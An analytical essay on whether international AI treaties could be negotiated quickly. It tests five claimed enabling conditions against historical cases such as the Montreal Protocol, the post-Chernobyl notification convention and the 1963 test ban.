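# Does advanced AI lack the conditions that made past treaties fast?

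## Fast treaties and the five conditions they are said to share

Treaties that restrict weapons or hazardous technologies usually take years to negotiate, and some never take effect. A few moved much faster. In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed after eleven days of final talks to stop testing nuclear weapons everywhere but underground. In 1986 governments adopted a convention on warning each other about nuclear accidents, five months after the reactor explosion at Chernobyl. Limits on the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer took about nine months of formal negotiation, and a ban on anti-personnel landmines took about a year. Here, a "fast treaty" is one whose formal negotiation took no more than about two years, when comparable agreements took many years or failed.

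Researchers have drafted treaties on artificial intelligence, and a common objection is that no such treaty could come quickly because AI lacks advantages that the fast treaties had. People usually mention five: the banned thing had substitutes, a visible shock had frightened governments, the banned thing had little military value, the rule was narrow enough to check, and the major powers consented.

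The reply deserves some suspicion, because people also expected several of the treaties that succeeded to fail. The Quaker United Nations Office, which has long worked behind the scenes at UN negotiations, recounts in a briefing paper that when six organisations launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, most governments opposed a ban and assumed the campaign would fail. In December 1997, 122 states signed a treaty banning landmines. The ozone case looked little better in 1985, when a convention signed in Vienna committed states to cooperate on research but limited no chemicals, because several governments and the industry opposed limits. The Montreal Protocol set limits two years later.

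A treaty can be surprising without being fast, though. The same briefing paper describes the Cartagena Protocol, which covers trade in genetically modified organisms. Many thought it impossible too, and it took four years of talks, including one outright breakdown.

### From proposal to entry into force

A treaty begins when a government, a UN body or, less often, a campaign proposes a rule. States then decide whether to negotiate on it. Some negotiations take place in a standing forum such as the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where any of the 65 members can block a decision. Others take place at a conference that one government convenes for the purpose.

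Adoption is when the negotiators settle the final text. Signature is a government's declaration that it intends to join. The government should not undermine the treaty after signing, but the treaty does not yet bind it. Ratification is a state's formal acceptance under its own law, which in the United States requires the consent of two thirds of the Senate. Entry into force is when the treaty starts to bind the states that have ratified it. The treaty's text sets the conditions for this, usually a certain number of ratifications followed by a waiting period.

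So there are several ways to measure how long a treaty took. The dates for four fast treaties are below, followed by those for two slow ones.

| Treaty | Formal negotiation | Adoption of the text | Entry into force | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Final talks 15–25 July 1963 | 5 August 1963 (signature) | 10 October 1963 | 2 months |
| Early Notification Convention (after Chernobyl) | July–September 1986 | 26 September 1986 | 27 October 1986 | 1 month |
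| Montreal Protocol | December 1986–September 1987 | 16 September 1987 | 1 January 1989 | 15 months |
| Mine Ban Treaty | October 1996–September 1997 | 18 September 1997 | 1 March 1999 | 17 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1984–1992 | 3 September 1992 | 29 April 1997 | 4 years 8 months |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 1993–1996 | 10 September 1996 | Not in force | More than 30 years |

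The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would also end underground tests, is hard to classify. Its formal talks took less than three years, not far outside the limit for a fast treaty. It counts as slow because governments had discussed such a ban since the 1950s and the text requires ratification by a fixed list of states with nuclear technology, several of which have refused.

### Was the Mine Ban Treaty the fastest?

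Writers on the landmine ban often claim that the treaty came about unusually fast. Human Rights Watch's press release *Historic landmine ban treaty takes effect* (1999) says it became binding law "more quickly than any major treaty in history". The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's anniversary account (2017) says governments negotiated it "in record time". *The Hague and Ottawa Conventions* (Rutherford, 1999) makes the same claim in an academic journal, but its footnote cites only the landmine campaign's own website.

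The claim is false as stated. The Mine Ban Treaty took effect about fifteen months after it opened for signature, and three other treaties took effect faster. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, a major treaty, took 66 days. The Early Notification Convention took a month, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, took less than nine months.

These gaps mostly reflect what each treaty required before it could enter into force. The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) needed the consent of three states and a thirty-day wait, and three states consented on the day it was adopted, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's circular on the convention. The Partial Test Ban Treaty needed only its three original parties to ratify. The Mine Ban Treaty needed forty ratifications and then a wait of about half a year, so its entry into force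 within fifteen months is impressive. The narrower claim that it was the quickest of the well-known arms treaties needing thirty or more ratifications still holds. The obvious comparisons are the treaties on nuclear proliferation, chemical weapons, cluster munitions and the arms trade.

The landmine negotiation was not the fastest on record either. It took 425 days from the invitation by Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, to the signing ceremony. Rutherford compares it with the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, which opened on 18 May and had agreed three conventions and three declarations by 29 July, including bans on poison gas and expanding bullets. But the landmine process was remarkably fast for its time, when disarmament talks could run for decades, and some governments thought Axworthy's deadline "foolhardy".

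### Two clocks

The table covers only the time from the start of formal talks to the agreed text. It leaves out the serious work on the problem before those talks, which took up most of the time that went into these treaties.

The best evidence on the long clock comes from *Evolution of Treaties* (Bennett, 2025), a study for the Secure World Foundation, a space policy think tank. Bennett interviewed 21 negotiators, diplomats and other specialists, and compiled a database on ten treaties from a list of 35. Bennett chose the ten based on how many relevant states had ratified, how well parties complied, how much harm the treaty had reduced, and whether the sample covered a range of treaty types.

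Bennett's main conclusion is that most arms control treaties are "decades in the making", and on this account a short negotiation is often the last stage of a long process. Government scientists worked on ways to verify a chemical weapons ban for some thirty years before the convention existed, and did similar work for the test ban. When the politics changed, with the end of the Cold War for the chemical weapons ban and Bill Clinton's election for the test ban, negotiators already had the technical answers.

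Bennett's own database suggests that the conclusion is a little too strong for some of the fast treaties. It fits the agreements on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but it fits the two humanitarian bans less well, and Bennett describes the preparation for both bans as "moderate". The landmine campaign began in the early 1990s and had its treaty by 1997, and work on cluster munitions began in the early 2000s and produced an agreed text in 2008. The database is muddled on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, with talks starting in 1962 and a first proposal in 1963. The three powers had opened test-ban talks in Geneva in 1958, five years before the eleven days in Moscow. The Montreal Protocol followed the Vienna Convention, and a decade of argument about the science before that. Even the Chernobyl convention built on non-binding guidelines from 1985.

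So the long clock ran for years in every fast case, and for decades in some slow ones. The ten treaties are not enough evidence to determine whether it must run for decades.

Another weakness of the sample is that Bennett picked treaties that had largely succeeded. Bennett hoped to add a section on failed initiatives, but the interviewees, though they agreed there must be plenty, could not identify them precisely enough. The study therefore cannot show that failed initiatives lacked the features the successful treaties had in common. The interviewees also lean Western, as Bennett acknowledges.

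Bennett reports that, with notable exceptions, shorter negotiations are likelier to succeed. Part of the reason must be that talks finish quickly when states already agree. Bennett gives more weight to the risks of long talks. The longer they last, the more chances there are for a government to fall, a security crisis to intervene, or experienced delegates to rotate out and leave successors who do not know why their country objected to a clause. Rutherford adds that a deadline can itself help. Axworthy's deadline forced governments to declare their positions earlier than they would have liked, and each declaration made it harder for the next government to hold out.

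If the preparation before formal talks counts, then the date when formal talks on AI begin is a poor guide to how long a treaty would take. Preparation has started. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty and lists groundwork that could begin at once. (Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.) But a draft from researchers is far less preparation than thirty years of verification work by government laboratories.

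### The five conditions

The list of five conditions combines proposals from different scholars, who disagree about two of them. An enabling condition here is a feature of the problem or the politics that supposedly makes quick agreement more likely.

Substitutes exist when the users of a banned thing can get most of what they want some other way, at a cost they will accept. The standard example is the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the protocol's success to identifiable alternative technologies, scientific consensus and financial help for poorer countries. The usual list of five conditions leaves out the last two, which may be a mistake.

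A visible shock is an event, or an unmistakable threat, that makes the danger concrete to governments and voters. Bennett finds that arms treaties are overwhelmingly reactive, and could name only one clear exception, a 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons. In a study of early nuclear governance that appears in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, the historian Waqar Zaidi and the political scientist Allan Dafoe argue that a sense of crisis made radical plans for international control of atomic energy respectable after 1945. Those plans failed, which shows that a shock can start negotiations that don't end in agreement.

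Low military value means that a state gives up little fighting power by agreeing, usually because other weapons do the job as well or better. Bennett reports low military value for all ten treaties, but this takes a generous reading of "low", since the ten include limits on nuclear weapons. Rutherford also describes the weapons banned at The Hague and Ottawa as having marginal military use. Paul Scharre, who writes on military technology, argues in an extract from *Army of None* (2018) in the same compilation that states may also accept a ban on a new weapon because they are unsure of its value and would rather not start a race to find out.

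A narrow scope that others can check means a rule with a clear boundary and some way to notice when a state crosses it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists clear lines first among the circumstances that favour arms control and judges broad bans on AI unlikely to succeed. Scharre draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that everyone understands "no gas", while "some gas" raises questions about how much and where.

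This condition combines clarity and verification, but a treaty can have one without the other. Clarity seems to help nearly everywhere. It is more doubtful that verification, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement, makes treaties faster. Bennett finds that a verification system makes it harder to agree on a text, though treaties that have one tend to work better afterwards. Rutherford reports that the landmine negotiators left inspections out on purpose, partly so that more states would sign.

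The consent of the major powers means that the states with the most to lose from a rule support it, or at least do not fight it. Bennett regards sponsorship by a large state as hugely important in the vast majority of cases, and as indispensable for nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the superpowers saw restraint as in their own interest, and that the same will be true of AI. Rutherford takes the opposite view. Middle powers such as Canada, Norway and South Africa carried the Mine Ban Treaty through even though the United States, Russia and China all stayed out.

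### Three kinds of AI agreement

"An AI treaty" could mean several things, and the five conditions bear on them differently.

In a notice agreement, states promise to warn each other of dangerous AI incidents and keep a communication channel open, without limiting the technology. The Early Notification Convention is the obvious model. Because states give nothing up, it hardly matters whether AI has substitutes or how useful it is to armies.

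A use ban is a promise not to use AI for a named purpose, such as launching major military action without a human decision. The military value of the banned use matters a good deal, and so does checking compliance. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues for negotiated rules on autonomous weapons and cites the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspection system, as a warning.

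A development limit is a cap or halt on building AI systems above a set size or capability. It could be a compute threshold, which limits the number of calculations used to train a system. The 2025 draft on superintelligence falls into this category, as does *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses what such limits should achieve and when states should lift them. (Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.) All five conditions apply fully to development limits, which are usually what people have in mind when they call an AI treaty hopeless.

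### The pessimist's argument

*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) summarizes the pessimist's case. The Montreal Protocol shows that swift action is sometimes possible, but AI changes quickly, and governments neither agree about it nor show much will to act together. Zaidi and Dafoe note that private companies build AI and that its dangers are harder to picture than a destroyed city. They also note that AI's strategic value has no obvious ceiling, whereas a state that can already retaliate after a nuclear attack gains little from more warheads. *The AI Risk Spectrum* adds that AI involves more kinds of actors and more immediate competition than climate change does.

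Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Fast treaties had the five conditions.
2. AI lacks the five conditions.
3. So a fast AI treaty is unlikely.

Step 3 does not follow from the first two alone. Suppose that slow and failed treaties had the conditions just as often as fast ones did. Then the conditions would tell us nothing about speed, and AI's lack of them would not matter. The argument needs a further premise:

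- Treaties that lacked the conditions seldom came fast.

People rarely state this premise, and a sample of successes, like Bennett's, provides less evidence about it than about the others. The Mine Ban Treaty is some evidence against it, because it was concluded quickly without the consent of three major powers.

The next five sections test premises 1 and 2 together. Each examines whether the fast treaties had one of the conditions and whether AI has it, distinguishing between kinds of agreement where the answer differs. The section on whether the conditions separate fast treaties from slow ones then tests the unstated premise, using the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Bennett treats as an outlier, as a hard case. The section on forecasting bias examines the conclusion, including whether people who now think an AI treaty unlikely are reasoning from these differences or repeating the mistake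 of those who dismissed the landmine ban.

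## Substitutes for what is banned

The first of the five conditions is that the banned thing has substitutes. Some are already on sale when talks open, and others are developed only because a rule makes it worthwhile. Nobody sells a replacement for more capable AI, so anyone who hopes for a limit on its development has to argue either that people can do without a replacement or that a treaty would lead to one.

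Some fast treaties did not need substitutes. The Early Notification Convention banned nothing, and the 1963 test ban left the nuclear powers free to test underground. The idea that substitutes make treaties fast comes mostly from the Montreal Protocol.

### What CFCs did, and who made them

The protocol mainly restricted chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which General Motors' laboratories developed as a refrigerant in the 1920s. Earlier refrigerants included ammonia, which is toxic, and propane and butane, which are flammable. CFCs were neither toxic nor flammable, and they cost little, so manufacturers also used them in aerosol sprays, foam insulation and the cleaning of electronics. Robert Reinstein, who negotiated the protocol's control measures for the United States, explains in an oral history for ADST, an archive of diplomats' recollections, that water left a trace on computer chips and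 CFCs did not. The protocol also covered three halons, chemicals that put out fires in aircraft cockpits. The American and Soviet governments wanted to keep those for military use.

Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, count fewer than half a dozen major producers of CFCs. DuPont, the largest, had more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone there. DuPont paid for research, campaigned against regulation, and put the industry's contribution to the American economy at $8 billion a year and 200,000 jobs. Consumers still cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most of them. Replacing CFCs in sprays was easy because other propellants worked nearly as well, but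 refrigerators and air conditioners had no such alternative.

### Why DuPont changed its position

According to Dialogue Earth, DuPont identified a chemical called HFC-134a as a replacement for CFCs in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. It then stopped funding the research because, according to Maxwell and Briscoe, the candidates were too toxic or too expensive, and no customer would pay more while CFCs remained legal. Pressure from regulators had also faded, partly because the US National Academy of Sciences had cut its forecast of ozone loss from more than 10% to between 2% and 4%.

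In September 1986, the year after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, DuPont announced that it would support an international limit on CFC emissions. The company said alternatives could be on the market in volume in "roughly five years" if someone provided the incentives, which neither customers nor regulators had yet done.

DuPont presented the change as scientific caution, but Maxwell and Briscoe found a commercial motive as well. The aerosol ban had left American producers with too many factories, and CFC prices, after inflation, had been flat for more than a decade. The replacements would sell for five to ten times as much, and few rivals had the engineering skill to make them. But they would have a market only if governments restricted CFCs. DuPont also expected strict American rules sooner or later and preferred a global limit that bound its European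 competitors too. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, is more cautious, writing that the reasons for the shift "remain unclear".

DuPont wanted to cap the growth of CFCs, but the protocol cut them by half. When governments adopted the text in September 1987, a DuPont spokeswoman told reporters that there was no need for cutbacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. She added that alternatives were five to seven years away and would cost two to five times as much as CFCs. DuPont did not promise to stop making CFCs altogether until March 1988, after the treaty and after worse news about ozone.

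### Costs, trade and money for poorer states

The US government expected switching to cost far less than doing nothing. The Environmental Protection Agency's estimates, reproduced by Sunstein in 1985 dollars, were that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, mainly by preventing skin cancers up to 2165. If the United States made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still be $1,373 billion. A separate study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers also strongly favoured the protocol and helped settle a dispute inside the Reagan administration. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, called the study "a major break".

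The details of estimates that run to 2165 deserve little trust, but even if the benefits had been a hundred times smaller, they would still have exceeded the costs. Sunstein's argument also depends only on officials having believed the comparison. He uses the same comparison of costs and benefits to explain why the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. According to influential estimates at the time, that treaty would have had high costs and low benefits for Americans.

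Other governments had less to gain. Britain's main producer, Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), did not yet have substitutes, and the European Community wanted only a freeze. The United States first proposed a 95% cut, and the two sides settled on 50%.

Countries that stayed out posed another problem. Barrett (2008) explains in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that if only some countries restrict an industry, it moves to the others. The Montreal negotiators addressed this with trade restrictions. Parties would stop trading CFCs with countries outside the treaty, draw up a list of restricted products that contained them, and study whether to restrict products made with them. Reinstein says this was a message to countries like South Korea, which could otherwise have sold cheap refrigerators containing CFCs to countries whose own manufacturers had stopped using them. Every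 important country eventually joined, and Reinstein recalls that the parties never had to impose the restrictions.

The Montreal Protocol gave poorer states a ten-year grace period in 1987. Rich countries didn't agree to a fund, initially $400 million, until the parties met in London in 1990 to strengthen the treaty. *The AI Risk Spectrum* adds financial help to the list of conditions. The fund helps to explain why nearly every country eventually joined, but it came too late to explain why the text took only nine months to negotiate.

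### Were the substitutes ready in 1987?

Edward Parson, a law professor who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, says in Legal Planet's *How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout* (2026) that the usual account, in which alternatives were already available, is "almost entirely wrong". He says the threat of deep cuts drove companies to develop the alternatives. *The success and failure of the Montreal Protocol*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the opposite order, with industry changing its mind only after it had found substitutes. Sunstein also leans toward this view, attributing the 1986 shift to progress on safe replacements.

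DeSombre, in *The experience of the Montreal Protocol*, agrees with Parson that no substitute was "readily apparent" when talks began, but also calls the case "remarkably particular". The chemicals were few and man-made, their uses were limited, and it was fairly simple to give their producers a reason to stop.

Most of this disagreement goes away once one asks about each use separately.

| Use | Replacement in September 1987 | What happened next |
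|---|---|---|
| Aerosol sprays | On sale; American makers had already switched | Use fell quickly elsewhere |
| Foam food packaging | Available at slightly higher cost | American makers soon agreed to drop CFCs |
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | Chemists knew the candidates, but testing was incomplete and factories for most of them did not exist | DuPont planned to sell HFC-134a by the end of 1990 |
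| Cleaning circuit boards | No equivalent solvent | Electronics firms moved to water-based cleaning, or to processes that needed no cleaning |
| Halons for fighting fires | Doubtful | The protocol only froze them, from 1992 |

Parson is right that in 1987 nobody could buy a CFC replacement for refrigeration or electronics, the biggest remaining uses. The other side is right that chemists had known for years which molecules to try. The treaty then pushed companies to turn these candidates into products faster than the industry had forecast. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, reports that in 1988 producers did not expect to sell HFC-134a before 1993, and that a year later DuPont brought the date forward to 1990. DuPont spent more than $75 million on alternatives in the two years after the protocol. Falkner warns against giving governments all the credit, though, since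 companies chose which replacements to develop, and those choices affected how quickly governments could tighten the rules.

The negotiators had good reason to expect a substitute, though none was ready. The company best placed to know had said publicly that replacements would take about five years once the rules required them. The treaty gave industry until 1999 to cut by half.

Some of the early replacements also damaged the ozone layer, though far less, and the parties later had to restrict them too. Another replacement, HFC-134a, is a powerful greenhouse gas.

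### What an AI agreement would have to replace

An agreement to give notice restricts nothing, so it needs no substitutes. A ban on using AI for a task usually has one, because a person can do the task instead. If states promise not to launch major military action without a human decision, commanders keep making those decisions as they do now. They give up some speed, and the military value of that speed is a separate question.

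A development limit is much harder. Three things could stand in for the more capable systems it would forbid.

Existing models are the obvious substitute for those that a cap on new training would ban. The cap would normally leave existing models in use, and companies would keep finding better ways to apply them. A programmer or translator who relies on AI today would lose nothing. But existing models couldn't do work that requires better ones, such as research beyond the current generation's abilities, or provide the lead that each company and government hopes to gain from the next generation.

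Specialised systems would cover some of that research. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has been of great scientific value even though it isn't a general model. But each specialised system needs its own data and developers, and many valuable tasks, such as running a project or writing a large piece of software, can't be reduced to a narrow problem. Companies pay for general models largely because one model can do many jobs.

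Slower development would deliver the same systems later. For society this may be the best substitute of the three, since only the benefits during the delay are lost, although a patient waiting for a drug can lose the whole benefit. For a single company or country, it is no substitute unless rivals slow down too. The Montreal Protocol's trade measures solved this problem, and an AI agreement could try something similar by denying advanced chips or market access to countries that stay out.

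### The money at stake

The CFC market was worth $2.7 billion a year in 1988, or perhaps $7 billion to $8 billion in today's money (Los Angeles Times, *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*). OpenAI alone had annualised revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November 2026 (Fortune, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, 2026). Its rival Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading on 19 November (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in the year (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, 2026).

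Much of this value must rest on systems that don't exist yet. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). In 1986 CFCs were an old product with thin margins, and DuPont could expect to earn more from their substitutes. A limit on AI development would forbid the future systems, which are the part of the business that investors have paid for.

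This weakens a comparison people sometimes draw between the two industries. In an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum under a post by Dlal, one side calls Montreal an exceptionally easy problem, partly because so few plants made CFCs, and the other replies that AI is concentrated too, with only a handful of companies at the frontier. That is roughly true, although Chinese developers are not far behind the American ones. But concentration helped in 1987 because the biggest firm stood to profit from the change. When all the firms in an industry expect to lose from a rule, a few of them can fight it more easily than many could.

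### Could a limit create its own substitute?

An optimist can answer that CFCs also looked irreplaceable in 1985. Industry warned of ruin, but replacements arrived ahead of schedule once companies believed that CFCs were going away. A limit on AI development might work the same way. If companies could train stronger systems only after showing that they could control them, methods of control would become worth billions, and companies would put their best people on the problem. In the meantime everyone could keep using today's models, whereas the Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that people were already using.

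Some proposals would also make a limit cheaper to comply with, though they wouldn't replace what it forbids. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) proposes tradable permits for frontier computing power. Companies that invested in evaluation, security and safeguards would face lower costs, and scarce computing power would go to the uses that people valued most. The Montreal Protocol offered an earlier, more limited form of this flexibility by letting producers close some plants and shift output to others, even across borders, so that the remaining plants could run close to full capacity.

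The best objection to the optimist is that AI's dangers may be harder to separate from its benefits than those of CFCs were. CFCs were dangerous because of their chlorine, and chemists could remove it and still have something that cooled a refrigerator. With AI, the ability that makes a system useful to a drug company, such as planning and carrying out long research projects without help, may also be what makes it dangerous. If so, a system with most of the benefit would carry most of the risk.

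Rules can also encourage the wrong substitutes. A company facing a cap on computing power has a strong incentive to look for training methods that need less of it. These methods would be true economic substitutes, but they would produce the systems the cap was meant to prevent. Early CFC replacements had a milder version of this problem because they still destroyed some ozone. The parties could correct it because scientists could measure how much ozone each chemical destroyed.

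An optimist can reasonably reply to the point about chlorine that the danger comes from a lack of control rather than from ability itself. A highly capable system that reliably did what its operators intended, and that refused to help with a weapon, would be the equivalent of HFC-134a. Whether anyone can build one is an open technical question, and probably the main crux. In 1986 DuPont had a named chemical, a patent and a date. If a leading AI developer could say with similar confidence which method of control would work and how many years it needed, the Montreal comparison would become a good one. Without that, a limit would depend on people's willingness to do without highly capable systems.

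It is easier to measure how much customers would give up under a cap. They would lose little if they readily stay with last year's models when these are cheaper. But if they pay large premiums for each new release and abandon the old one within months, existing models are a poor substitute for better ones.

Governments might still accept a large loss if the danger were large enough, as the American estimates for ozone suggest. Suppose a development limit cost the United States $5 trillion. Counting only American lives, at $10 million each, which is somewhat less than federal agencies use, human extinction would cost the country about $3,400 trillion. The limit would then pay for itself if it cut the chance of extinction by about 0.15 percentage points. *The AI Risk Spectrum* collects experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, including 20% from Yoshua Bengio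 and below 0.01% from Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. On Bengio's estimate, the limit would be worth the money even if it removed only a hundredth of the risk, while on LeCun's it would not be worth it even if it removed all of the risk.

The experts' figures are not strictly comparable, since they often cover different periods and different kinds of catastrophe, but they differ far too much for better estimates of the cost to settle the matter. American officials in 1987, by contrast, could put a price on delay, because scientists had estimated as early as 1971 that losing 1% of the ozone layer would cause 7,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year.

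## A visible shock

Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs were destroying ozone, and governments first agreed to limit the chemicals thirteen years later. Gaps like this are common, and the usual explanation is that governments do not act on a danger until an event makes it vivid. This is why a visible shock is on the list of conditions.

Here, an event or threat counts as a shock only if it has four properties. The public can see it, and people can trace it to the technology rather than to bad luck or one person's incompetence. It frightens the leaders who would have to sign a treaty, and it points to a remedy they could ask for.

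An expert warning usually has only the last of these. The 1974 paper on CFCs was one such warning. Another was *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back international work on ways to pace automated AI development. Such warnings may be right and can prepare the remedy, but a leader can always find another expert who is less worried.

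### Do treaties need a shock?

Bennett finds that arms treaties are overwhelmingly reactive, counting those that respond to imminent disasters as well as to actual events. The exceptions mainly concern weapons of doubtful use, which states could give up without a scare. One of Bennett's examples of a triggering event is India's 1974 nuclear test. It convinced the main exporters of nuclear technology that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, in force since 1970, was not enough, so they formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten export rules.

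The finding is weaker than it looks, because "imminent disaster" could describe the whole Cold War or the steady toll of landmine injuries, and governments rarely write treaties about issues that don't worry them. A sample of successes also can't show how often a shock leads to no treaty. Staff at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had wanted a binding convention on reactor safety since the 1960s, but their arguments "fell on deaf ears" for many years, according to Fischer's *History of the IAEA*. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 brought more advice and more safety missions, but no treaty.

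Bennett adds a political obstacle, since states must be willing to publicly call an activity dangerous before they can control it. No state has yet described another's conduct in space as a use of force. Some avoid even calling anti-satellite weapons tests "irresponsible", possibly because they want to keep the option of running their own. Governments that hope to gain from military AI have the same reason to choose their words carefully after an accident.

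### Chernobyl

In the early hours of 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine lost control of a reactor during an experiment. Its power surged to an estimated hundred times the normal level, and an explosion lifted a 1,000-tonne cover plate. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. According to Fischer, 28 people died of radiation sickness within three months, and about 116,000 had to leave their homes that year.

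Chernobyl had all four properties. Radiation detectors across Europe registered it, and nobody could attribute the readings to anything but a reactor. It alarmed governments far beyond the Soviet Union, and they set conflicting food rules, so strawberries that were legal in one country could be banned in the next. The alarm was out of proportion to the dose. United Nations scientists calculated that people in the worst-affected region of Europe outside the Soviet Union would receive an average of 1.2 millisieverts over seventy years, about what people get from natural sources in six months. The remedy was also obvious, because the neighbours' main complaint was that nobody had told them about the accident.

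Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, flew to Moscow in early May, and on 21 May the agency's board called for a group of government experts to draft two agreements. Experts from 62 states met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August, as recorded in the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). One text obliged states to give early notice of a nuclear accident, and the other set out how they could help each other after one. A special conference adopted both on 26 September, five months to the day after the explosion. The notification convention took effect on 27 October and the assistance convention the following February. Fischer calls this a "speed record" for agreements between governments.

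The experts nearly failed to agree on which accidents to cover. Iran wanted to include nuclear weapons and weapon tests, but the American expert had instructions to oppose any reference to weapons until the day before the meeting ended. The chairman then proposed an extra article under which states "may notify" others of accidents outside the main duty. The American accepted it, explaining that the world's public urgently wished to see a convention. Public pressure had moved the United States within a day, but only to accept voluntary notification. The Soviet, British and Chinese experts also indicated that their governments would report weapon accidents voluntarily.

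The conventions left a good deal unregulated. Italy had argued for a duty to report any significant release of radiation, but the final text covers only accidents that could matter to another state. A state that receives a request for help decides for itself whether to give any, and on what terms. Most importantly, the September conference left safety to each country. Neither convention contained a rule about how to build or run a reactor, although Fischer attributes the accident chiefly to defects in the reactor's design.

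A binding treaty on reactor safety took much longer. Germany's environment minister proposed one in 1991. Experts held seven drafting meetings, governments adopted the text in 1994, and it took effect in October 1996, ten and a half years after the accident. It covers only civilian power stations on land, and its drafters declined to make the IAEA's detailed standards compulsory.

States have rarely used even the duty to give notice. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1998), no state had formally invoked the notification convention in its first twelve years. Brazil used the assistance convention in 1987, after a radiation accident in Goiânia.

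Fear of another accident was only one motive. Indonesia's delegate told the IAEA conference that Chernobyl had dealt nuclear energy "a near-fatal blow" and that the industry's future was at stake. Governments that wanted nuclear power therefore had a reason to reassure the public quickly, and promising to warn neighbouring countries was an easy way to do it. After an AI disaster, companies and governments that feared a public revolt against AI might similarly back a notice agreement within months, hoping it would reduce public pressure on AI development.

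### How much did the ozone hole matter?

British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985, and governments agreed to halve CFC production in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987. Many accounts say the discovery led to the agreement. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* describes the protocol as "spurred on" by the discovery, and ADST gives a similar account. But Benedick (2005), the chief US negotiator, told the US Senate that the protocol was preventive action, "not a response to harmful developments or events", and that the dangers were speculative at the time.

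The dates support Benedick on one point. The Vienna meeting that authorised talks on a protocol took place in March 1985 (EARTH Magazine, *Benchmarks*), two months before the British paper, so the hole can't explain why the talks happened.

It might still explain why they produced real cuts when the Vienna meeting had agreed on none. Experts interviewed for GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* stress that people could see pictures of the hole and feared skin cancer. But until 1988 the hole lacked one of the four properties, because nobody had shown that CFCs caused it. The standard models had not predicted it, and some scientists thought changes in the wind might be responsible, so delegates could not confidently cite the hole as evidence that CFCs were destroying ozone.

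Proof that CFCs caused the ozone hole came in March 1988, six months after the signing. Benedick recalled in 2001 that governments then moved quickly to strengthen the treaty, and in 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000. Benedick was a negotiator and may have liked an account that credited diplomats with foresight. Even so, the sequence suggests that the hole added some pressure before 1987 and much more once scientists had traced its cause by flying instruments into it. Tracing the cause of an AI accident would take a comparable effort, and investigators would need access to the system and its records, which its owner may not want to give.

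### Fallout, the missile crisis and the test ban

Either of two shocks might explain the test ban of 1963. The earlier one was radioactive fallout. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and the explosion was two and a half times as powerful as the bomb's designers had expected. Radioactive ash fell on nearby islanders and on a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator died that September. Within weeks of the test, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. Scientists later found radioactive strontium from the tests in milk and in children's teeth.

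The public could see this danger and knew where it came from and what would stop it. But leaders in Washington and Moscow were more afraid of falling behind each other than of strontium, and they took nine years to sign a treaty.

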